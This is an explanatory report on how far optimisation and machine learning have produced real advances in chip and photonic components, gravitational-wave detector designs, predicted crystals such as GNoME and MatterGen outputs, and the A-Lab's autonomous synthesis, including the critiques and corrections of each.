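In August 2026, Live Science's *'Beyond human intuition'* reported that AI had designed chip components 500 times smaller than engineers "could ever imagine". The underlying paper is *Inverse-designed silicon nitride nanophotonics*, by researchers at Harvard and the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light. They designed, built and tested wavelength splitters, mirrors, and sorters that separate light by the shape of its beam. The mirrors are a few micrometres across and reflect up to 98.5% of the light, according to Harvard SEAS's *Algorithm-Designed Photonic Circuits Beyond Human Intuition*.

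The algorithm used gradient-based optimisation, according to Optics & Photonics News' *Unlocking More Compact Photonic Components*, so it is AI only in the broad sense. Schul and colleagues say that such tools in general "are not intelligent or creative".

The factor of 500 compares the components' size with that of conventional ones, not how well they handle light. Harvard gives it as "about 500" for each component, while the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light's *Beyond Human Intuition* (2026) says "up to 500". Conventional components are especially large in silicon nitride because it confines light less tightly than silicon does. A component that an engineer had designed to be as small as possible would be a harder baseline to beat.

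### Princeton's radio chips

Radio-frequency chips send and receive the signals in phones, car radars and satellite links. Metal patterns connect their transistors, and the shapes of these patterns determine which frequencies pass and how much power is lost. Engineers usually start with a standard template and adjust it. According to the abstract of an IEEE IMS conference talk, *AI-Enabled End-to-End RF and RFIC Design* (2026), there is no reason to believe that this method gives the best design.

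Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton, with colleagues at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, published a different approach in 2024. A neural network predicts how a metal pattern will transmit and reflect signals, and an evolutionary search uses these predictions to improve the pattern. *Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways* reports that the team used the method to design antennas, filters and power splitters. Using the neural network cuts design time from as long as weeks to minutes. In Electronics Online's *Researchers leverage AI for wireless chip design*, Sengupta said of the designs, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better."

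The team built and tested several designs, including an amplifier for very high radio frequencies, according to All About Circuits. Sengupta described the work in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2026. Toohey (2026) summarises his account in *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, reporting that the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency, and that a diffusion model can now produce a structure ready to fabricate in about six minutes.

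These figures come from real chips. A second group, at the University of Southern California, has had success with algorithm-designed amplifiers. Its work won the best paper award at a leading radio-chip conference in 2025, according to USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026). But a record among existing circuits doesn't show how much the layout contributed, because those circuits can also differ in their transistors, manufacturing process and intended use.

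### Gravitational-wave detectors that exist only in simulation

Gravitational waves slightly stretch and squeeze space. The LIGO observatories detect them by comparing laser light from two perpendicular arms, each 4 km long. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) searched for better arrangements of the lasers and mirrors. They described a grid of optical parts whose smallest version has up to 187 adjustable parameters. Making a mirror almost perfectly transparent effectively removes it, so a gradient-based search can move smoothly between different layouts.

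The search used about 1.5 million processor-hours and found 50 designs more sensitive than Voyager, a proposed upgrade of LIGO. The team first optimised Voyager's settings for each frequency range, which made the comparison fairer. At 10–30 Hz, where signals from very early black holes might appear, the best new design was up to 9.5 times as sensitive as the original Voyager but only 2.2 times as sensitive as the optimised one. At the high frequencies where merging neutron stars might leave a signal, the best new design was up to 5.3 times as sensitive as the optimised Voyager.

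The optimiser also exploited gaps in the simulation. When the team checked too few frequencies, the optimiser produced detectors with very narrow peaks of sensitivity at those frequencies. The main comparison left out thermal noise, which comes from the random motion of atoms in the mirrors' coatings. The team calculated this noise for simplified versions of the designs and found it unacceptably high in those with very short cavities between the mirrors. Raising the minimum cavity length from 10 centimetres to 5 metres reduced the noise, but the design for general use still needs better coatings to achieve its full advantage at low frequencies. Nobody has built any of these detectors.

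### Why these problems suit computers

Krenn and colleagues suggest that computer search can succeed when a problem has a huge number of possible designs, a reliable and reasonably fast simulator, and a well-defined objective. Antennas and passive optical components meet all three conditions unusually well.

Maxwell's equations predict very accurately how waves will behave in a known arrangement of metal, silicon and glass. Friction and contact, which a simulation of a door latch has to include, are harder to predict. Solving Maxwell's equations can be slow, especially in three dimensions, but a simulation costs far less than making a chip. Engineers can also simplify the problem. The ST5 program treated the satellite as an infinite metal plate, and the team then checked the best designs on a plate of the right size.

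The finished chip also matches the design closely, because a foundry prints the pattern directly onto it and there are no parts to assemble. An irregular pattern costs about the same to print as a regular one if it obeys the foundry's rules. Finally, a few numbers, such as the loss at each wavelength and the width of the device, describe most of what the customer wants, whereas a bracket's designer also has to consider fatigue, inspection and unplanned loads, such as a person standing on it.

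These conditions hold less well for a complete radio amplifier, because its transistors heat up and distort strong signals. Princeton's neural network predicts the behaviour of the metal structures around the transistors, the part of the problem that Maxwell's equations describe.

### Does a strange shape mean a better design?

Most possible designs look strange, whether or not they work well. If the 2015 splitter's square consisted of pixels 40 nm wide, it would have 70 × 70 = 4,900 of them, each either silicon or air. Of the 2^4,900 possible patterns, only 2^2,450 would be symmetrical about the middle. The specification sets targets for only four numbers, the light reaching each output at each wavelength, so a great many patterns could satisfy it about equally well. An optimiser does not choose among them at random, but it favours tidy patterns only if tidiness improves performance or an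 engineer requires it, as one did with the four matching arms of the ST5 antenna.

Very different shapes can also do the same job. One of the first two ST5 antennas had forked arms and the other did not, yet both outperformed the helix. A search can also arrive at a familiar design. The program that Piggott and colleagues used in 2019 produced a light-dividing coupler that strongly resembles a conventional type, although it was not programmed to copy one. Georgia Tech's refined splitter looks like the textbook version with rounded corners and slightly reshaped ends, and it has some of the best evidence of an improvement over a conventional design.

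Unusual shapes have the clearest advantage when space is tight. Hiesener and colleagues write that topology optimisation helps most when the aim is to make a device as small as possible. Textbook methods already give a moderately good splitter at the larger sizes in foundries' standard libraries. Many of the strangest optical components look as they do because the program had to fit a complicated function into a few micrometres. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much light the customer is willing to lose to save space.

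Small features can make a design's performance sensitive to fabrication errors. The University of Stuttgart's *Paper published in scientific reports* describes an inverse-designed coupler that loses less than 1 dB when passing light between a fibre and a chip. Fabrication errors of 10 to 20 nm add another 1 dB, which more than doubles the loss. Designers can reduce this sensitivity by including likely errors in the optimisation, as NASA's team did with its bent wires.

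A strange design can also be hard to understand, which makes it harder to repair or adapt. By removing parts that contributed little, Krenn and colleagues worked out how three of their detectors function. Much of what remained was familiar physics in an unusual arrangement, such as using the pressure of light on a mirror to amplify a signal. The simplified neutron-star detector, however, was only half as sensitive as the original.

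## How many of the crystals predicted by machine learning are new?

Software can propose new materials by choosing which elements to combine and where to put each atom. In November 2023, Merchant and Cubuk announced in *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* that Google DeepMind's AI tool GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystals, including 380,000 stable ones. Nearly all of them exist only as calculations, and chemists disagree about how many would count as new if someone made them.

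### How a computer judges stability

A crystal is a pattern of atoms that repeats in three dimensions, and the repeating block is called the unit cell. Density functional theory (DFT) uses quantum mechanics to estimate a crystal's energy. It works with the overall density of electrons at each point, because tracking every electron separately would take far too long. A DFT program shifts the atoms and resizes the cell until the energy stops falling. It then gives the energy relative to the pure elements, usually in electronvolts (eV) per atom.

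A compound with less energy than its elements can still be unstable, because it may break up into other compounds. Suppose the pure elements A and B are at 0 eV per atom, the compound AB is at −0.50, and a proposed crystal, A₃B, is at −0.20. The four atoms in A₃B could instead form one unit of AB and leave two atoms of pure A. Two atoms would then be at −0.50 and two at 0, an average of −0.25. The proposed crystal is 0.05 eV per atom above that, so it would release energy by separating into A and AB.

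In general, the lowest energy that any mixture of rivals can reach at a composition x is

E_hull(x) = min Σ wᵢEᵢ, with Σ wᵢxᵢ = x, Σ wᵢ = 1 and wᵢ ≥ 0,

where rival i has energy Eᵢ per atom and composition xᵢ, and contains a share wᵢ of the atoms. On a graph of energy against composition, these values form the *convex hull*, which looks like a string pulled tight beneath the points. In the strict sense, a crystal is stable if it lies on the hull.

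The hull includes only crystals whose energies someone has calculated, so a crystal that counts as stable can lose that status when a new one is added. In the example, an A₃B crystal at −0.27 would count as stable until someone found A₂B at −0.40. A mixture with one atom of pure A for every three atoms in A₂B would average −0.30, which would leave A₃B 0.03 above the new hull. The energies also apply only at absolute zero, and they don't show how to make the crystal. A crystal above the hull can still exist. Diamond, for example, lasts even though it is slightly less stable than graphite.

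### GNoME's search

GNoME (graph networks for materials exploration) uses neural networks to approximate density functional theory (DFT) calculations quickly. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that treats each atom as a node and links atoms less than 0.4 nanometres apart. Each atom starts with numbers that identify its element. The network updates these numbers several times, using those of the atom's neighbours, and then combines the numbers from all the atoms to predict the crystal's energy.

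The search began with a network trained on about 69,000 materials from the Materials Project, a public database of DFT calculations. Over the whole project, a program created more than a billion candidates by swapping elements in known crystals. The network filtered out those it predicted to be unstable, and DFT calculations checked a selection of the rest. The results became new training data, and the stable crystals became starting points for more swaps. Over six rounds, the network's average error fell from 0.021 to 0.011 eV per atom, and the share of the checked candidates that DFT confirmed as stable rose from under 6% to over 80%.

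The 2.2 million crystals were stable compared with those in earlier databases. But many competed with one another, like A₃B and A₂B above, and only 381,000 were on the updated hull. By July 2023, other researchers' databases together had about 48,000 stable crystals.

Merchant and colleagues repeated some of the calculations with a more accurate form of DFT, and 84% of the crystals with two or three elements remained stable. They also found that other scientists had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals. That is 0.2% of the total, but chemists have probably never tried to make most of the others, so it isn't a success rate. A more informative check used the Materials Project, which gained 3,182 compositions after the team took its starting data. GNoME had found 2,202 of them, with the same structure in 91% of cases.

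### The chemists' critique

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), the experimental chemists Cheetham and Seshadri examined the first 250 entries in a public archive of about 2,000 GNoME crystals, then ten random entries from the full list of 384,870. They found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, believable and useful.

Some entries were implausible. One had 30 fluorine atoms for every two metal atoms, with many of the fluorine atoms paired as molecules of fluorine gas. About 11% of the full list contains radioactive elements that are rarely practical to use, such as actinium. A ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium. Other entries were close copies of known compounds. For example, a predicted potassium neodymium arsenate is almost identical to a phosphate that chemists described in 1976.

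All ten random entries had structures that were already in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), which now holds more than 320,000 structures, according to *Generative Models for Crystalline Materials* (2025). Some of the compounds could still be new. One, for example, has the structure of a known calcium copper phosphide, but with strontium and thulium in place of the calcium. Ten is also a small sample. Merchant and colleagues reported 45,500 new types of structure, so at least 12% of their stable crystals should have one. If exactly 12% did, a random sample of ten would include no such crystals 28% of the time.

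In 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*, Google DeepMind said that it stood by all its claims and that scientists had already made hundreds of the predicted materials. It also said it had deliberately used known structures with different elements. That choice is reasonable, since Cheetham and Seshadri note that chemists rarely find an entirely new type of structure. They also consider the general approach sound. But the reply does not address their main concern, that many of the crystals would not form as predicted.

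### When elements share a position

That concern is about *site disorder*, in which different elements share one kind of position in a crystal. The same position may hold terbium in one unit cell and samarium in the next, with no regular pattern. A standard DFT calculation needs a definite atom in every position, so it describes an ordered version of the crystal.

Heat favours disorder because there are far more disordered arrangements than ordered ones. If two elements share positions equally and at random, the free energy falls by kT ln 2 per shared position, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 1,000 kelvin (about 730 °C), this is 0.06 eV. One GNoME crystal, TbSmSeO₂, has separate positions for terbium and samarium. If they shared positions, two of every five atoms would be on shared sites, and disorder would lower the free energy by about 0.024 eV per atom. An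 ordered arrangement would have to lower the energy by more than that to be the stable one at this temperature. Cheetham and Seshadri consider this highly unlikely, because the two metals have the same charge and are almost the same size. They expect a disordered crystal with the structure of La₂SeO₂, which chemists have known since 1960.

One known structure can lead to many such predictions. Yttrium and the 14 rare earths that Cheetham and Seshadri describe as chemically very similar can form 105 pairs, each with a new formula. GNoME's search counted a formula as new if it was missing from two databases of calculations, so a new mixture of similar elements in a known structure could be counted as new.

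About 61% of GNoME's stable crystals trace back to a step that can replace some of an element's atoms and leave the rest. This can produce real ordered compounds if the two elements are different enough, but it also produces ordered versions of what would really be mixtures. The crystals' symmetry suggests that these ordered versions of mixtures were common, because giving similar elements separate positions usually lowers a crystal's symmetry. The four most common symmetry types on GNoME's list, which cover about a third of the entries, all lack a centre of symmetry. Among the 24 most common types in the ICSD, only one lacks a centre, and it accounts for 1% of the structures.

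Software can catch some of these cases. Yamazaki, Huang and colleagues wrote a program that works out which more symmetrical, disordered crystals a prediction could derive from, then searches the ICSD for them (*Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions*, 2026). They found that generative models with built-in symmetry rules were two to four times less likely to produce ordered versions of known disordered crystals. Classifiers trained on real crystals can also estimate what share of the predictions in a database are likely to be disordered, according to *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026).

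### MatterGen and its test compound

Microsoft's MatterGen generates crystals directly. It is a diffusion model, like OAT, the model for mechanical parts, but it removes noise from the elements, their positions and the shape of the unit cell. Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues trained it on about 608,000 crystals (*A generative model for inorganic materials design*, 2025). They then fine-tuned versions of it on crystals with known properties, so that users can request a particular stiffness or magnetic strength.

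Generating crystals can be more efficient than screening a list of them. With 180 DFT calculations of stiffness, MatterGen found 106 very stiff crystals that met its developers' standards for stability and novelty, while screening found 40.

Zeni and colleagues used a looser standard for stability than GNoME's. They accepted crystals up to 0.1 eV per atom above the hull, so the A₃B crystal at −0.20 would pass. In a sample of 1,024 generated crystals, 75% met this standard, but only 3% were below the hull of the known crystals.

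A referee objected that the team's definition of novelty was inadequate, according to the journal's *Peer Review File*. In response, the team added about 117,700 disordered crystals to its reference set and wrote a program to recognise ordered versions of them. Under the new definition, 61% of the generated crystals were new.

For a laboratory test, Zeni and colleagues used MatterGen to generate about 33,000 candidates, each aimed at one of four values of bulk modulus, which measures resistance to being squeezed from all sides. Filters reduced these to 75, and experts chose four to make. One attempt succeeded, producing what the team identified as TaCr₂O₆. MatterGen had predicted that tantalum and chromium would occupy separate positions in the crystal, but in the real one they shared positions.

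The target was 200 gigapascals (GPa). The team estimated 158 ± 11 GPa from four measurements, with a maximum of 169 GPa. It used the maximum as its best estimate because gaps in the powder sample had probably lowered the readings, and it reported a result within 20% of the target. The 158 GPa estimate is 21% below the target.

### Was the compound already known?

Juelsholt (2026) concluded in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* that MatterGen had predicted a compound from its own training data. In the early 1970s, chemists had described a disordered crystal with the same structure but equal amounts of tantalum and chromium. This crystal was in the reference set the MatterGen team used to check for novelty, and the training data contained at least three ordered versions of it.

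The formula TaCr₂O₆ was new in that nobody had reported that exact ratio of tantalum to chromium, which is probably why the novelty check found no match. But chemists already knew that the two metals could mix in this structure over a wide range of ratios. Juelsholt argues that a new ratio within such a range matters only if it has a particular advantage. TaCr₂O₆ does not seem to have one, as the known compound has a higher reported bulk modulus, 181 GPa.

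The team may not have made TaCr₂O₆. When it analysed its X-ray data, it set the thermal motion of the atoms to zero, which is physically impossible and distorts the estimated proportions of the elements. Juelsholt reanalysed the data and found that tantalum made up 43% of the metal atoms, which is closer to the 50% in the known compound than to the 33% in TaCr₂O₆. He also found that some of the remaining chromium was in an impurity that made up 10% of the sample, not 2% as the team had estimated. He cautions that his own figures could be wrong, because the team did not describe its instrument well enough.

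Juelsholt did not contact the MatterGen team before publishing, and Microsoft does not appear to have replied publicly. On its website, Microsoft describes TaCr₂O₆ as "a novel material".

The finding undermines MatterGen's only successful synthesis in that study, but one compound is little evidence about the rest of its output. Among the other published predictions, Juelsholt found no known compounds except some iron oxides, which Zeni and colleagues had already identified as probable ordered versions of disordered crystals. MatterGen also generated more than 2,000 crystals that people had made but were not in its training data, so it can propose crystals that form in practice.

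### A map of known crystals

Nguyen, Cao and colleagues (June 2026), in *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery*, compared predictions with a much larger record of real discoveries. They mapped 167,500 ICSD crystals reported up to 2015, described each with 213 numbers based on its elements and the surroundings of its atoms, and grouped similar crystals into families. The families reflect the history of the field. For example, the earliest member of a family of 378 copper-based superconductors dates from 1987, the year after the discovery that started research on them.

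Chemists now mostly add to existing families. In the 1930s, 40% of new entries started a family, compared with 2.6% in the 2010s. To see whether predicted crystals follow the same pattern, Nguyen and colleagues redrew the map using only crystals known by 2010. They counted a later crystal as part of a family if it fell within the distance from the family's centre that contains 95% of the existing members. They tested samples from GNoME, MatterGen and three databases of DFT calculations, including Alexandria, which has grown to about 15 million calculations, according to Pires, Cavignac and colleagues (2026), in *Materials research with a general-purpose agent*.

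| Source | Crystals sampled | Within a known family | Formula in the ICSD since 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real crystals reported after 2010 | Not applicable | 60.6% | Not applicable |
| MatterGen | 386 | About 48% | 4.9% |
| GNoME | 5,000 | 36.4% | 0% |
| Materials Project (predictions only) | 5,000 | 35.8% | 21.8% |
| JARVIS-DFT | 5,000 | Between 24% and 36% | 17.7% |
| Alexandria | 5,000 | About 24% | 1.9% |

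MatterGen's crystals most resemble real discoveries, and Alexandria's resemble them least. GNoME and the Materials Project are nearly tied, so departing from known families is not unique to AI. The samples ranked in the same order when the team drew the map with crystals known by 1990 or 2000. The order may be different in the full databases, though. The GNoME sample comes from crystals that Google DeepMind made public, and it is unclear how the company chose them. The JARVIS-DFT and Alexandria samples contain only crystals above the hull.

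The map seems to contradict Cheetham and Seshadri, who thought that GNoME's crystals were too much like known ones, because it takes account of the elements as well as the structure. About 77% of the sampled GNoME crystals have atoms in familiar ratios, but 96% combine elements that do not appear together in the modern ICSD record. One contains dysprosium, holmium, aluminium, osmium, palladium and platinum. Every crystal in the sample is new if a new formula is enough, but a chemist who looks for new structures, and expects dysprosium and holmium to share positions in a crystal, would count far fewer.

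A predicted crystal can also be new but impossible to make. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) applied two machine-learning filters for whether a crystal can be made to 554,054 GNoME structures on or very near the hull, and 92,310 of them (17%) passed both. Such filters learn from crystals that chemists have already made, so they may reject some that could be made but are unfamiliar. Nguyen and colleagues suggest a direct test: have an automated laboratory try to make predicted crystals at various distances from the known families and record how often it succeeds.

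## Has AI led to materials that were made and proved useful?

Before a predicted crystal can become a product, someone has to find a recipe that produces it, confirm that the resulting powder is the predicted compound, and measure the property that makes it interesting. A manufacturer then has to make it in quantity at a reasonable cost, and it has to do its job better than the material it replaces. Cheetham and Seshadri would reserve the word "material" for compounds with some demonstrated use, according to 404 Media.

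Most of the predicted materials have not been made. When *From prediction to realization* appeared, chemists had made only several hundred of the millions. The materials scientist Gerbrand Ceder said in Popular Science's *Tony Stark would love this new experimental materials lab* that finding a recipe can take two weeks, or chemists can still have none after six months. His group in Berkeley built a robot laboratory, the A-Lab, to speed up the search.

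### How the A-Lab works

The A-Lab makes inorganic compounds by mixing powders and heating them. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how a program chose the lab's targets from the Materials Project. The program selected compounds that were missing from the ICSD and lay on the convex hull or less than 0.01 eV per atom above it. It left out radioactive, toxic and very rare elements, along with compositions that appeared in a handbook or a large collection of published recipes. Of the remaining 432 candidates, 146 were likely to be stable in air, and the team picked 58 whose starting powders were easy to get.

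Machine-learning models trained on 33,343 published procedures proposed up to five recipes for each target. They selected starting powders that had been used to make the known compounds most similar to the target, much as a chemist would. Another model suggested the heating temperature. Robots then weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground up the product and placed it in an X-ray diffractometer.

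A crystal scatters X-rays strongly at certain angles, which depend on the spacing of its atoms. The pattern of peaks helps identify the crystal, but a powder often contains several compounds whose patterns overlap. In the A-Lab, a neural network trained on simulated patterns proposed which compounds were present. A second program checked the proposal by *Rietveld refinement*. This method calculates the pattern a mixture should produce, then adjusts the crystals' dimensions and proportions until the calculated pattern fits the measured one as closely as possible. The A-Lab counted a recipe as a success if the target made up more than half of the sample.

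When the first recipes failed, the program planned new ones by assuming that the powders react two at a time and that a reaction stalls if the early steps release nearly all the available energy. Attempts to make one target, CaFe₂P₂O₉, tended to stall at two intermediate compounds with only 0.008 eV per atom left to release. The program found a route through a different intermediate that left 0.077 eV per atom, and the yield rose by about 70%.

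### Forty-one new compounds, or none?

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, published in November 2023, reported 41 novel compounds from 58 targets after 17 days.

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon objected on social media, and then joined Leslie Schoop of Princeton and others for a full analysis. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined 43 compounds, including two that the robots had made with human help, and concluded that none was new. The A-Lab team had classed 36 of the 43 as full successes. Leeman and colleagues found errors in 35 of those:

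- In 24 cases, the prediction was an ordered version of a known disordered compound, and nothing in the data showed that the atoms were ordered.
- In 18, the calculated X-ray pattern fitted the measured one so poorly that it proved little.
- In eight, the team had analysed the data with a different structure from the one it had predicted.
- Three compounds were already in the ICSD.

Some compounds had more than one of these problems. For example, the predicted structure of Mg₃NiO₄ put magnesium and nickel in separate positions, which should produce an extra X-ray peak at about 21°, but the peak was absent. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide have the same crystal structure and can mix in any proportion. As the proportion of nickel rises, the width of the unit cell falls steadily from 4.214 ångströms for pure magnesium oxide to 4.172 for pure nickel oxide. The A-Lab's sample measured 4.203, so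 magnesium made up (4.203 − 4.172)/(4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 74% of the metal, close to the three quarters in the formula. The robots had made the right composition, but it was a mixture that chemists had studied for years.

Five other compounds were relatives of Naples yellow, a lead antimony pigment that the ancient Egyptians used. In three of the five, the elements that were supposed to be in separate positions scatter X-rays almost identically, so even a perfect analysis of the X-ray pattern could hardly have shown whether those elements were ordered.

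Ceder replied in December 2023 with more data that he said confirmed the syntheses. According to Chemistry World (2024), he had "no doubt" that a person could analyse the patterns better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. That is a fair defence of publishing imperfect automated analysis, but it doesn't support the claim of novelty, which depends on what the powders were.

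In *Author Correction*, published in January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. After reanalysing the patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of the other 40 successes and found the remaining four inconclusive. These are not the same 36 compounds that the critics examined. The official result is now 36 of 57 targets, or 63%, and the paper's title no longer includes the word "novel".

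Much of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. The corrected article counts a disordered version of the target as a success, whereas Leeman and colleagues don't consider it new if that disordered compound was already known. Under either definition, the A-Lab can make many of the compositions it aims for, but the study offers no good evidence of a discovery. The study also identified the compounds without testing whether they were useful.

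Only 30% of the A-Lab's 353 recipes worked, and a target's calculated stability did not clearly predict whether the robots could make it. Slow reactions hindered 11 of the 17 targets the lab failed to make. In a few cases, the calculations were probably wrong. For example, DFT places LaMnO₃, a compound chemists have often made, 0.12 eV per atom above the hull, which made a competing target look stable when it probably is not.

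People make such mistakes too. *Data integrity in materials science in the era of AI* (Reeves-McLaren and Moth-Lund Christensen, 2026) reports that errors affect 20–30% of analyses that characterise materials. The A-Lab's developers have since published a method that passes ambiguous X-ray results to a human expert (Dairaghi, *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*). According to *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026), the laboratory now also measures how well battery materials conduct ions, and it works through experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. This speed does not show how many useful materials the experiments produce.

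### The study that MIT disowned

The results of the economics paper *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) can't be relied on, though for a few months they seemed to be the best evidence that AI was producing useful materials. The paper described an experiment in which a large American company gave 1,018 scientists an AI tool that proposed new materials. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and product innovation rose by 17%. The top researchers supposedly nearly doubled their output, while the bottom third hardly benefited. If real, the results would have covered the whole path from prediction to product.

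Toner-Rodgers was a doctoral student at MIT, where two leading economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the work. The European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service both cited it, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*. In January 2025 Charles Elkan, a computer scientist, wrote to the two economists with doubts. He thought the technology sounded too good for the date the company had supposedly introduced it, and he wondered why any company would keep such a valuable tool secret.

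MIT investigated the paper and announced in May 2025 that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". In MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), Acemoglu and Autor add that nobody should rely on the paper's findings. MIT also asked for the paper to be withdrawn from the preprint server that hosted it. Privacy law prevents the university from disclosing what its investigation found.

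In *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, the journalists Dugan and Lahart compared two drafts from 2024 and found that the number of research teams had dropped from 421 to 221 in five months. Corning and 3M, the only two American materials companies Elkan knew to employ so many scientists, denied running the experiment. Toner-Rodgers told other students that he had used real company data but had faked the agreement allowing him to use it.

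A materials specialist might have been suspicious earlier. *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted*, a post by a computational physicist, points out that the company supposedly used the same tool for very different classes of material, including ceramics, glasses and polymers, and that glasses are extremely hard to model. The withdrawal removes the large industrial experiment that many people thought had settled whether AI helps materials scientists, but it doesn't show that AI fails to help them.

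### How far have newer cases got?

Language-model agents can now carry out much of the computational search. Vals AI's *Two Room-Temperature Antiferromagnetic Semiconductor Candidates* (October 2026) presents two magnets that a team of Claude Opus 5.5 agents found for computer memory. In the calculations, both have no net magnetism but can still sort electrons by spin. Nobody has measured this predicted property in either material. One is a new compound, while the other should be much easier to test because chemists first made it in 1999.

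Finding a way to synthesize the new compounds is a serious obstacle. Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* tests how well language models can find electrical insulators that conduct heat well, which would let chipmakers stack memory and processors without overheating them. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the seven models, found an average of four candidates per run. Only one of its candidates had a plausible synthesis route, and the other six models found none that did. The company is trying to make the candidates in its own laboratory. Any it makes will have to compete with insulators that factories already know how to deposit.

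Smaller projects have made a few new compounds. Dairaghi describes a 2024 study, led by Joseph Montoya of the Toyota Research Institute, that used machine learning to screen three-element oxides for about $2.50 in electricity per compound identified. The team chose six to make and reported one new crystal, a compound of calcium, ruthenium and oxygen. A group led from Singapore reported making two more new oxides in 2025.

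AI can also help with the recipe for a material that people already want. Haozhe Wang's group at Duke University gave a language model the published literature and details of the laboratory's equipment, and asked it for settings to grow a two-dimensional semiconductor. The crystals grew on the first attempt, although Wang's students had expected months of trials, according to 孙 (2026), in *一个材料科学家，敢把实验室交给AI*. Nobody ran those trials for comparison, so the time saved is an estimate. One success also doesn't show that the recipe works reliably, which matters more to a manufacturer.

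Aalto University's *Researchers identify new superconductors, unlocking process that could yield thousands more* (June 2026) announced that physicists had used machine learning to discover two new superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance. To be useful in magnets, a new superconductor would have to compete with niobium-titanium, which hospital scanners already use. That alloy needs cooling to below about 10 kelvin, but manufacturers can draw it into long, tough wires.

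A catalyst found with the help of AI has shown a measured improvement in a working device. In 2025 an MIT group reported using CRESt, a system that combines AI models with laboratory robots, to test more than 900 combinations of elements in three months. The best catalyst contained eight elements. In a fuel cell that runs on formate, a simple salt, it delivered 9.3 times as much power density per dollar as pure palladium. That figure includes the price of the metals, so the catalyst is not 9.3 times as active. There is also not yet a large market for formate fuel cells in which to prove the catalyst useful.

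### Is the problem a shortage of data?

Smit and Garcia (2026) argue in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery* that the methods behind image and language generation will not transfer directly to materials. Those methods relied on enormous collections of examples. Materials data are scarce and synthesis is complicated, so they think AI can turn predictions into real materials only when combined with deep chemical insight.

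The scarcity has several causes. *The AlphaFold moment for materials is not any time soon* points out that a material's behaviour can depend on anything from the spacing of its atoms to cracks centimetres long, which spans eight orders of magnitude. A database of crystal structures covers only the smallest of those scales. Researchers also rarely publish failed experiments, so many models learn from successes alone, according to AlphaGalileo's *From “dark data” to smart labs* (2026). Even a published success may depend on one laboratory's furnace and habits, which is why Wang's group told its model what equipment the group had.

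Supporters of automated laboratories answer that robots can produce the missing data, because they work consistently and record every failure. Lauren Walters of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory told Dairaghi that the resulting datasets "are going to absolutely revolutionize the field". Zhang, Jia and colleagues (*Digital materials ecosystem*, 2026) want to join databases, theory and automation in a single loop, so that each experiment improves the next prediction. More such laboratories are opening, including one at the University of Nottingham, which Attwood reported in November (*Nottingham develops self-driving laboratory for advanced materials discovery*, 2026).

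The A-Lab's results partly support both sides. In 17 days it recorded roughly 250 failed recipes, which would normally have stayed in notebooks. It also identified 88 reactions between pairs of compounds, and could use them to predict the outcomes of untested recipes and cut the number worth trying by up to 80%. But the rules that made those reactions useful came from chemists' understanding of how powders react, which is the kind of insight Smit and Garcia have in mind. More data will also help less if the labels are wrong. If a robot mistakes a known mixture for a new compound, it will record a false success, and later models will learn from it.

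Automated laboratories could make and measure known crystals without better predictions of new ones. Schoop told 404 Media that chemists knew of about 50,000 distinct inorganic crystalline compounds but had measured the properties of only a fraction of them. Recipes already exist for many of these compounds.

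## Can software design a better robot body?

A robot's body does nothing useful until a program controls its motors, so to compare two bodies fairly, researchers have to find a good controller for each. This makes robots harder to optimise than brackets or antennas, and most of the work has stayed in simulation. In the few cases where researchers tested a software-designed body against a human-designed one, the software-designed body did better on a narrow measure such as jump height. But those human designs were not the best that experts could produce, and people still design the bodies of most humanoids.

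### A search inside a search

A robot's *morphology* is its body plan: the shape, number and arrangement of its parts. If J(b, c) is the score of body b with controller c, such as the distance it walks in ten seconds, the task is to find

max_b [ max_c J(b, c) ].

Finding the inner maximum usually takes a full run of reinforcement learning, in which a simulated robot practises for hundreds of thousands of steps, and the outer search needs another run for every body it tries. Sam Kriegman, who designs robots at Northwestern University, says in Reuters' *AI-designed 'metamachines' keep moving after damage* (2026) that nobody knows whether a design is good until it has had "the opportunity to learn".

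Cutting short the controller training for each new body saves time but biases the search. Suppose a robot walks at 1 metre per second with a controller tuned to its legs. A version with longer legs could reach 1.3 metres per second after full training, but it reaches only 0.3 with the old controller. A search that scores the new body too early will discard it and keep testing small variations on the old one.

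The best body also depends on what the controller is rewarded for. *Debate2Create* (2025) points out that a penalty for energy use can make an agile body crawl.

### Evolving body and controller together

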